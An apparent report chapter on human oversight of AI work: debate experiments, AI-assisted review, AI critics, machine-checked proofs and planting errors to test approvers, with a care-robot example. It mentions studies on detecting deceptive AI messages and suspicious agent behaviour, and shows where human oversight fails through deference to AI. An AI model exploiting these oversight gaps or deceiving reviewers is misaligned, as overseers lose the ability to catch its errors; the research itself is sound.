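The early results were mixed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2024 a critic model called CriticGPT improved people's performance, but people and AI together did no better than the model alone. The paper also describes an earlier test of asking small questions, which helped with facts and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The questions covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

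Debate has been tested for longer. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see, and in 2024 it also helped weaker AI judges in that setup. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, so some of the early benefit may have come from the judge learning what the hidden text said.

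### Newer debates, with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. They wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. One pair was about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research or restricted an existing market. Non-expert judges picked a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three short turns, and then picked again.

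The debates raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, from worse than guessing (50 per cent) to somewhat better. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19, where debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9 per cent and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 per cent.

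These results are encouraging for errors outside an approver's experience, but the experiments were small. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human decisions across five experiments, or roughly a hundred for each. Judges who had read one debate did not do significantly better on a related question about the same topic, so an engineer who followed a debate about one severity rating might be no better at judging the next. A weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent, but it requires several judges.

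The comparison with a single adviser also overstates the benefit of debate. In these experiments the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer as often as the right one, so trusting it could not help. A real AI system argues for the answer it rates as best and is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Confirmation bias* that they knew of no published test in which human judges using any such method had outperformed human judges who simply heard a modern AI's own answer and reasons. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 scored about 85 per cent on the questions before reading any debate, far above the human judges' score after the debates. Asking the AI would therefore have produced more accurate answers than relying on the judges. But an approver is there to catch the AI's errors, and cannot do so by accepting whatever it answers.

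A cheaper AI model is not a dependable replacement for the human judge. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90 per cent but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's, from 85 to 79 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. In that comparison, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

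### Help that brings people round to the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether people with AI help still catch what they would catch alone. They used 3,957 questions from eight sets of safety-related tasks, such as judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The 416 participants were recruited through the crowdworking site Prolific. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of help and three with another, which gave 35,613 judgements. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

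Without help, people were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone was right 65.3 per cent of the time. On 12.7 per cent of questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so anyone who could always tell which of the two to believe would have scored 78 per cent.

One form of help showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence so that people would not simply take the top one. The other form divided the task into small questions. Gemini 3 Flash filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the rest for them to answer. It then either divided the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the person to review.

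| Help | Overall accuracy without help | Overall accuracy with help | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, without help | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Small questions (Gemini) | 62.5% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Out of every 1,000 questions, Sonnet alone got 347 wrong. People without help answered 127 of these correctly, but people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers got only about 70 right. The people with help gained nearly as many correct answers on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, and a manager who looked only at that would conclude that the help was harmless.

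Listing the right answer among the candidates helped little. In the deception task, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the correct one was also on the list, people choosing from the list picked the correct answer 11 per cent of the time, much less often than if they had picked at random. In one item, an AI assistant told a user that people in the user's demographic group were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. When asked about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. All three people who worked without help recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet's candidates included both that reading and an argument that the reply was truthful, and two of the three people who saw them chose the wrong answer.

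Dividing the task into small questions was meant to give people the parts the AI was unsure of. But in the cultural-knowledge task, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the small questions and left nothing blank in 86.5 per cent of sessions, so people mostly reviewed existing answers. Sometimes those answers all supported the same conclusion. In one case, three people working without help all correctly identified which of two replies a user had preferred. Three others were given small questions whose answers all favoured the other reply, and they chose that one. The steps looked like careful reasoning, but each restated the model's original preference.

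The household-robot task is close to the elder-care case, and most adults bring years of experience in kitchens to it. When a detailed plan was unsafe, people were right 89.7 per cent of the time without help, 81.2 per cent with candidate answers and 84.9 per cent with small questions. On instructions that spelled out the objects and actions, people without help correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People who had the AI's help seem to have made less use of their own experience.

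Shi and colleagues caution that this is an observational comparison. They collected the three conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not confirm that participants were randomly assigned. In the household-robot task, only 11 people made all the unaided judgements, compared with 21 and 43 people in the assisted groups, so a few careful people could have raised the unaided score. But careless raters should do worse on every kind of question, and the assisted groups did better than the unaided group when the AI was right. Deference to the AI explains that pattern more easily than a difference in care does. Each method also used a different model, so nobody can tell which method is worse.

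The researchers then tried to combine the separate human and AI answers afterwards, mainly by using confidence to decide which to believe. Across 260 combinations of task, signal and method, the best rule for each still averaged 0.3 points below using only the human's or only the AI's answers, whichever were better overall. Blind parallel review could run into the same problem, since it also produces two separate answers. When they differ, the company needs an arbiter who can judge the matter, because a confidence score is not an adequate substitute.

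### When research makes a wrong answer look better

Recchia and colleagues tested two other kinds of help on people with little relevant knowledge. They asked 192 participants two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants knew the model was usually right. They gave a first answer, questioned the model freely for several minutes and then answered again. Half first read the model's arguments for both options, which amounts to a one-round debate.

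Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before they talked to the AI and 71 per cent afterwards, below the AI's own 75 per cent. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, but it made people more accurate when the AI's direct answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis, so the result needs replicating. It is still some of the better evidence for debate, because the AI in this experiment was right most of the time, as an AI in real use would be.

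Of the 192 participants, 72 got the right answer to the question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. In 20 of those conversations, the AI switched to the right answer. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by approaching the subject from several directions. A stronger model will contradict itself less often, including when it is wrong, so this skill may lose its value.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without it were right 74 per cent of the time. Experts judged that only about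 40 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. They apparently took support for any part of the AI's reasoning as support for its conclusion. The robot engineer could easily make the same mistake. In ten minutes of reading, the engineer would confirm that the draft cites the right standard and describes the joints correctly, then sign with more confidence despite still knowing nothing about dementia.

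A separate group of ten people researched the questions without AI and averaged 73 per cent, about the same as the others. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two did very badly. Ten people are too few to show that working without AI is better, but the result suggests that it may be worth looking for a few good independent researchers.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more optimistic results, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with an AI model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. On factual questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the AI, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. The gap was larger in a repeat of the experiment. If cross-examining the AI explained the improvement, longer conversations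 should have gone better. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they already knew the answers to and accepted the AI's answers to the rest.

The evidence for this is indirect, because hard questions could produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear on the reading-comprehension questions in the same experiment. But the explanation is plausible, and it matters because approvers who correct the AI only where they already know better will catch errors only within their experience. As models come to know more, these approvers will have fewer such corrections to make.

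### Making the error visible

The help in these experiments mostly gave people more arguments, which they lacked the knowledge to weigh. An approver needs less knowledge if the help makes an error show up as a plainly wrong result. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. A test goes further, because it can show an approver that something has failed even if they don't understand why.

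In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared obvious errors with silent ones. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a defect that the checks did not detect. Everyone was warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

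Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. Visible failures were hard to overlook because participants could not finish a task until the checks passed.

Programming experience made a large difference. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Similarly, familiarity with AI did not predict which radiologists would benefit from it.

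The particular defect mattered even more. One task was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Nine of 12 participants resolved this. In another task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping class times but also merged back-to-back classes, and only one of 12 participants resolved that. An approver can see either defect immediately in the right example. If a member pays a charge and gets a full refund, the balance should be zero, and an approver can see that a balance above zero is wrong without reading Python.

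Participants had more trouble thinking of an example that would expose the defect than recognising the defect once they had the evidence. They went beyond running the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. They produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35 cases, and recognised it in 30 of those. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements mentioned them. The participant tried an example that did and saw the code fail.

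A visible failure may also briefly make people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive.

Omissions are still harder to make visible. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users who reviewed an AI's data analysis flagged faulty logic more often than missing elements, and none identified the data features the AI should have included. A test reveals an omission only if the test covers the missing part.

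For the robot, the company can partly solve this problem by watching a realistic situation without deciding beforehand what to look for. It could disable the arm, place the robot in a care-home lounge for an afternoon with the residents' or families' consent, and have staff trigger each warning. If a resident walks towards the flashing light to see what it is, the engineer will understand the problem without any training in dementia. An afternoon is too short to reveal rare reactions, and somebody still has to choose a lounge with the right residents. But the engineer needs less imagination to notice a problem this way than to find the gap by reading a list.

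### What AI critics notice

AI critics can find some of the silent defects that people miss. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review 72 projects from a graduate statistics course under four sets of instructions, and compared its reviews with instructor-checked reviews by fellow students. With the basic instructions, the AI raised six or seven major points per project that the human reviewers had not. Some concerned code that ran without an error message but calculated the wrong thing, such as an analysis that used simulated data instead of the real data.

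The AI also missed about two-thirds of what the human reviewers had found. All four versions missed 271 points, most of which concerned what the results meant, whether the argument was coherent and how the work was presented. A smaller number required knowledge of the subject, such as how elections were classified as "free and fair" in a dataset. Giving the AI a detailed checklist changed which technical faults it emphasised, but it still missed the same broad kinds of points. These figures are approximate because AI agents matched the points between reviews. Lee and colleagues checked those matches and judged 75 per cent clearly correct, about 7 per cent incorrect and the rest open to dispute.

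In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist found the AI reviews very good on technical matters but thought the human reviews contained points that "can only come from years of experience".

An AI critic would probably be good at finding a force given in the wrong unit, or a severity rating that contradicts another on the next page. It would be less dependable on how residents behave, which is where the robot company's engineer needs help. A critic may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the draft. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same questions as each other more than on the same questions as people, with a correlation of 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between a model and the human answers. The engineer can therefore learn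 something from a critic's objection, but a lack of objections is only weak evidence that the draft is correct.

An approver can check some objections more easily than others. If the critic's objection is that two ratings conflict, the engineer can look at both. If the objection is that people with a certain kind of dementia tend to grab at moving objects, the engineer may find it equally convincing whether or not it is true. The objection is then useful as a question for a nurse, and the engineer should not settle it by how persuasive the critic's argument is.

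### When software checks every step

Mathematics offers the clearest case of a person approving work they could not have done. In a proof language such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal notation. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. By 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of research-level results. Someone who cannot follow such a proof can still run the kernel on it, and the kernel will reject a faulty step even if it comes with a fluent explanation.

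This avoids most of the problems that Shi and Recchia and their colleagues found. The person does not have to weigh arguments, notice contradictions or resist a confident tone. This holds even if the AI is much more capable than the person or is trying to mislead them about the proof.

However, the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to judge whether that statement matches what was meant. For example, according to Fermat's Last Theorem, no three positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose someone writing this in Lean forgets to require that the numbers be positive, then asks an AI to prove or disprove the statement. The AI can disprove it in a line, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The kernel will accept this disproof, which is valid for the statement as written but doesn't disprove Fermat's theorem.

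Other mismatches are harder to spot. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that type has no negatives, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different. If a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will accept a proof of a result that applies to nothing. The approver has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions. The method's main advantage is that these are usually far shorter than the proof. But reading them properly takes knowledge of the field, and a subtly wrong definition can be an error outside the approver's experience.

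Engineers can use the same approach on parts of the robot. Software might prove that the controller never moves the arm faster than a set speed while a sensor reports a person nearby. The engineer would not need to check the controller code line by line, but would still need to know whether that speed is safe for someone with fragile bones and whether the sensor detects a person lying on the floor after a fall, because the proof assumes both.

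### Choosing help by the type of error

A test is the best choice when the company can describe what failure would look like and produce it easily. The engineer can measure stopping distance, recalculate a force, or trigger an alarm and watch what happens. For work such as controller code, a machine-checked proof can cover every case described in the statement being proved, while a test covers only the cases someone tried. A person who knows the setting should help write the test or the statement, because the engineer would otherwise leave out the same things the draft left out.

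Some errors would take too long to show up in a test, or would injure someone first, such as an error about how a frail person falls when the robot lets go too early. If some people have learned about such errors from experience, the company should pay one of them to act as a second specialist and write down their own view before reading the AI's. None of the AI assistance in these experiments came close to replacing such a person. Carro and colleagues' judges were still wrong more than four times in ten after reading a debate.

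AI critique suits errors that the engineer can confirm once they are pointed out, such as contradictions, wrong units, faulty formulas and steps missing from a standard procedure. It can also suggest possible omissions with little effort. The company should ask the critic for specific faults and where to find the evidence for them. It should not ask for an overall verdict or a corrected rating, because in Shi and colleagues' study, people who saw the AI's answers did worse on the questions it got wrong than people who worked without help. The engineer should finish their own review before reading the critique, and pass any objection they cannot check to someone who can.

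For some remaining errors, there is no timely test, no specialist and no objection that anyone could confirm. Harm that may build up over years of living with the robot is one example. In these cases the company should not ask for approval. The managers and the assessment body should decide whether to go ahead, based on how much unknown risk to accept, and they can insist on being able to recall the robots.

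Dropping approval can also make sense when errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. If an approver changes almost nothing in the AI's wording of routine maintenance notes, and a mistake there wastes five minutes of a technician's time, the company could issue the notes without review and have the approver spend more time on hazards that could injure someone.

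## Testing approvers with planted errors

An approver who stops reading routine notes to concentrate on serious hazards is only useful if they catch errors about those hazards. Ordinary work does not show whether they do, because nobody counts the errors that get through. The company can find out by planting known errors in the review material and counting how many the approver catches.

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Software called threat image projection adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag and immediately notifies the screener if they spot it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant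 Leigh Coney suggests that banks occasionally inject errors into AI outputs, track whether reviewers detect them, and share the results anonymously with the team.

### Building the test

The classes of error to test come from the company's table of errors and approvers. For each class, someone with the relevant knowledge writes examples, and a second person with that knowledge confirms that they are wrong. Both also confirm that a set of other cases is free of errors, so the test measures false alarms too.

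Some of the planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. For the robot, a dementia nurse could complete a hazard list, and the company could delete one of the nurse's hazards to see whether the engineer asks for it. A list would count as clean if the nurse knows of no gap in it. If the engineer names a real hazard that the nurse overlooked, the company should count it as a discovery, not a false alarm.

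The errors should also vary in how obvious they are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gives detection rates for errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers by type and by severity, with a margin of error for each type. Most of the AI reviewers it covers caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, so a test of only blatant errors would overstate an approver's ability to catch errors.

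Approvers should know that the company plants errors, but not how many or when. An engineer who knows that a list contains three planted errors may stop looking after finding the third. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's own work. Airport screeners recognise some projected threats as artificial, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes others that appear where no terrorist would put them, because they would be too easy to find. For a hazard list, the simplest way to make a realistic error is to have the AI system write it.

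A colleague who is not an approver keeps a record of the planted errors and removes all of them, including those the engineer missed, before the hazard list goes any further. Somebody also has to collect the results. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that individual airports had not sent complete threat-projection data to the national database, which limited its use in training screeners.

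### Measuring how well an approver tells wrong from right

Suppose the company tests the safety engineer on 100 planted errors and 100 clean entries about mechanics, then on 100 of each about residents with dementia.

| Class of entry | Planted errors caught | Clean entries rejected | d′ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.81 | 0.22 |
| Dementia | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

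The sensitivity index in the fourth column is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area lies below the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. Similarly, z(0.70) = 0.524 and z(0.10) = −1.282. For mechanics, d′ is 0.524 + 1.282, or about 1.81. For dementia, z(0.30) = −0.524, so d′ is −0.524 + 1.282, or about 0.76.

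The formula assumes that each entry arouses some degree of suspicion in the engineer, and that wrong entries arouse more on average than correct ones. The engineer rejects any entry that arouses more suspicion than a certain threshold. If suspicion follows one bell curve for correct entries and another of the same width for wrong ones, d′ is the distance between their peaks. Someone who rejected entries at random would have a d′ of zero.

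Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate but leaves d′ unchanged. d′ therefore separates approvers' ability to recognise errors from their caution, but it should not be reported alone. In the earlier accuracy example, one approver caught 10 of 50 errors with no false alarms, and the suspicious reader caught 40 with 50 false alarms. Their d′ values are about 2.43 and 2.46, so they tell wrong from right about equally well, but the first approver missed four times as many errors.

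The value of 2.43 depends on a correction, because a false-alarm rate of zero would otherwise make d′ infinite. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, used the common rule of replacing zero with 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of cases, here 950. Results that depend on this rule are rough. For example, a single false alarm would have lowered the first approver's d′ to 2.23.

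### How many errors to plant

The standard error of d′ shows how far chance could have moved the result. If *H* is the catch rate among *N* planted errors, *F* is the false-alarm rate among *M* clean entries, and φ is the height of the bell curve at a given point, then

SE = √[ *H*(1 − *H*) / (*N* · φ(z(*H*))²) + *F*(1 − *F*) / (*M* · φ(z(*F*))²) ].

This gives a standard error of about 0.22 for each class in the example. The engineer's true d′ probably lies between 1.4 and 2.2 for mechanics and between 0.3 and 1.2 for dementia, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 planted errors and 20 clean entries per class, the standard error would be 0.48, and the dementia result would be compatible with the engineer being unable to tell errors from clean entries.

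A company can be 95 per cent confident that the engineer misses fewer than 5 per cent of errors if the engineer catches all of 59 planted ones. An engineer who missed 5 per cent of errors would have a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching *n* in a row, and this chance first falls below 5 per cent when *n* is 59. If the engineer misses one, the company needs 93 planted errors in total. Claiming a miss rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence takes 299 planted errors without a miss.

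Each of these numbers applies to one class of error, so they are large for a small company. If one entry in 50 contains a planted error, a test with 59 planted errors requires 2,950 entries. The company could test only the classes in which an error might kill someone, or test several engineers and report one result for the group. It should not merge the classes to reach the number sooner, because the merged catch rate in the example would be 50 per cent, which is wrong for both fields.

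### Noticing an error and rejecting it

An approver can notice an error and still let it through. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured what people thought of an AI's output separately from how they acted on it. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons. They recorded how far they agreed with each AI score and could revise their own. The researchers had changed 26 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about these changes.

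The raters disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted scores and 10 per cent of the AI's correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught 29 per cent of the planted errors that were off by two points and 55 per cent of those off by four. Their revisions separated planted errors from correct scores much less well than their stated agreement did. They revised 21 per cent of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17 per cent where it was correct.

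This reluctance to revise did little harm here because the raters had judged the videos before seeing the AI's scores, so keeping their own rating was usually a sensible response to a planted error. In AI-first review, the AI's entry stands unless the engineer changes it, so an engineer who doubts it but does nothing approves the error. The company should count an error as caught only if the engineer removes it or refuses to sign, and should record unspoken doubts separately.

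Even a little extra work can discourage people from rejecting an output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse-gas tables. Half only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right one. Those who had to type accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them. The robot company could let its engineer flag an entry with one click and pass it to a colleague.

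Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. However, Beck and colleagues scored people on seven figures, four of which were wrong, and that mix favours anyone inclined to reject. Where only one output in 20 is wrong, a sceptic's extra false alarms could outweigh the extra catches, so this result is a weak reason to appoint only sceptics.

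Participants caught far fewer errors when recognising them took a conceptual understanding of the reporting rules. They caught 31 per cent of these errors, compared with 82 per cent of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or emissions category. Lack of knowledge led participants to reject a right answer as well as to accept wrong ones. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but seeing this required knowledge of two ways to account for the emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent of participants judged it correctly.

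### Why people miss rare errors

An AI system's real errors may be much rarer than the errors planted in a test, and people are more likely to miss rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an earlier experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the pictures did.

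When targets are rare, people search less and want more evidence before they report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects in each picture when targets were rare. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people much less willing to report a target but had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from non-targets (d′). Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high.

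This makes d′ a better guide to ordinary work than a catch rate from a test in which half the entries are wrong. Suppose the rarity of errors raised the engineer's threshold by one standard deviation. The d′ for mechanics would still be 1.81, but the catch rate would fall from 70 to 32 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent. To get a realistic catch rate, the company has to plant errors sparsely in ordinary work.

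Planted errors can also make people better at finding real ones, apparently because errors then seem less rare. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for target letters that appeared in a small share of pictures. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra pictures that always contained a target, usually followed by feedback, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary pictures.

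The improvement depended on what the extra pictures contained. In one experiment the students looked for a T or an O, and one of these letters appeared in 80 per cent of the extra pictures. Detection of that letter rose from 71 to 79 per cent. For the other letter, it rose from 67 to 70 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. When the extra pictures never contained one of the letters, the students got no better at finding it. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often.

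The result suggests that frequent planted errors about motors could draw the engineer's attention towards motors without helping them catch errors about dementia, although a hazard list differs from a screen of letters.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a similar method on a working platform for labelling medical images. They had 290 people look for cancerous blood cells in a set of images. Some of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on these. Cancerous cells appeared in a fifth of the remaining images. When they appeared in half of the images with known answers instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but raised more false alarms.

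Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms, but their task produced hardly any to begin with. Other evidence is less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of seven remedies tested in an earlier set of experiments helped people find rare targets. That remedy, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planting errors may therefore help partly by making approvers readier to reject, which is worthwhile only where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

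Caruso and colleagues found that rarity raised people's thresholds more in experiments that gave feedback after every decision. Most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find, which may teach people to expect nothing. A company should tell its engineer promptly about each planted error, especially a missed one, but not congratulate them on every clean entry.

Adding approvers does not always solve the problem. In older data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51 per cent of cancerous cells when only a tenth of the cells were cancerous, and majority votes missed more. If three approvers each missed 60 per cent of errors independently, a majority vote would miss 65 per cent. If a single rejection sent an entry for checking, they would miss only 22 per cent. But if each approver also rejected a tenth of the correct entries, 27 per cent of correct entries would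 need checking too.

### Errors that nobody thinks to plant

A test can include only the kinds of error that someone has thought of. An engineer who designs their own test without help will fill it with faults in joints, motors and stopping distances, and will probably pass it.

Even a good test can leave such a gap. In the EduPanel study, Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that took outside subject knowledge to recognise, so the catch rate of 44 per cent covers only errors that a viewer could verify from the video. One video also contained an error that had not been planted and did take such knowledge to recognise. Its narrator said that DNA replicates in prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but it replicates before the division begins. The AI judge spotted the mistake, while all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct,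 and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

People with different experience can help add errors to the test, just as they can to the table of errors. Real incidents help too, because each may reveal an error that no one had imagined. When the company learns of an incident, it can plant the same error in another list and see whether its other approvers notice.

Planted errors also allow a rough estimate of how many real errors get through. If the engineer catches 30 of 100 planted errors about dementia and six real ones in the same lists, there were probably about 20 real ones, so about 14 got through. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones. Litvak cautions that nobody knows how the planted errors in the psychology papers compare with the errors in real papers. The estimate also leaves out any kind of error that wasn't planted.

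Another approach is to test what the approver understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that people who decide whether to deploy an AI system should show that they can explain and challenge the case for its safety, and predict what would happen if conditions changed. Approvers would also write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for a fictional robot company, but nobody has taken them yet. An engineer who writes "I do not know how residents will respond to the alarms" could reveal a gap that no planted error covered, but engineers can only report gaps they are aware of.

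### What to do about a failing result

The company should set a pass mark for each class before the test, based on how much harm a missed error could do. Otherwise a manager who needs the signature will be tempted to accept a score of 30 per cent. An engineer who fails on one class should stop signing for it until they improve on a later test, but can keep signing for the others.

The pattern of results can help the company decide what to change first, but only if it also has the engineer's results on comparable entries without an AI draft.

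| Result for one class | Likely reason | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Low d′ with and without the AI's draft | The engineer lacks the knowledge | Appoint another approver for this class |
| Low d′ only with the AI's draft | The draft discourages or distracts the engineer | Have the engineer judge first, or separately |
| High d′, but few catches and few false alarms | The engineer needs too much evidence before rejecting | Plant errors more often and give feedback |
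| The engineer records doubts but signs anyway | Rejecting takes effort or causes trouble | Make flagging easy and protect the time for it |

These are starting points, because tiredness or a badly written test can produce the same patterns. The company should repeat the test after making a change and whenever it adopts a new version of the AI, which may make different mistakes. Approvers may not notice that the AI has changed; most participants in the heart-sound trial did not. Regular tests also show whether an experienced approver's skill is fading.

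### When to remove the approver

Some approvers make the output worse by changing correct entries more often than they fix wrong ones. The best-known evidence on people and AI working together is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of experiments published up to mid-2023. A person and an AI together tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than the person alone when the person was stronger.

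AI systems have improved greatly since then, and newer trials show the same loss. In both the kidney-diagnosis trial and Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians with AI help scored below the AI alone. In the EduPanel study, seeing the AI's scores reduced the raters' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but the AI's average error was 0.55. This comparison is biased towards the AI, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read its comments. There are exceptions, such as the carotid study, where senior radiologists using DeepSeek-R1 did better than the model alone.

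A company can use its test results to work out whether its own approver lowers accuracy. The earlier formula for accuracy, with *w* for the share of wrong outputs, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, gives the answer. If every catch leads to a correct entry and every false alarm spoils one, approval raises accuracy only when

*w* · *c* > (1 − *w*) · *f*.

Based on the engineer's results, the engineer's review would improve accuracy only if more than 25 per cent of the AI's entries on dementia were wrong, or more than 12.5 per cent of those on mechanics. If 5 per cent were wrong, the review would lower accuracy from 95 to 87 per cent for dementia and to 89 per cent for mechanics. On accuracy alone, the company should stop having the engineer review either subject.

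But average accuracy does not reflect how severe a rare error can be. Suppose that a miss does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm. Approval then reduces total harm when

*k* > (1 − *w*) · *f* / (*w* · *c*).

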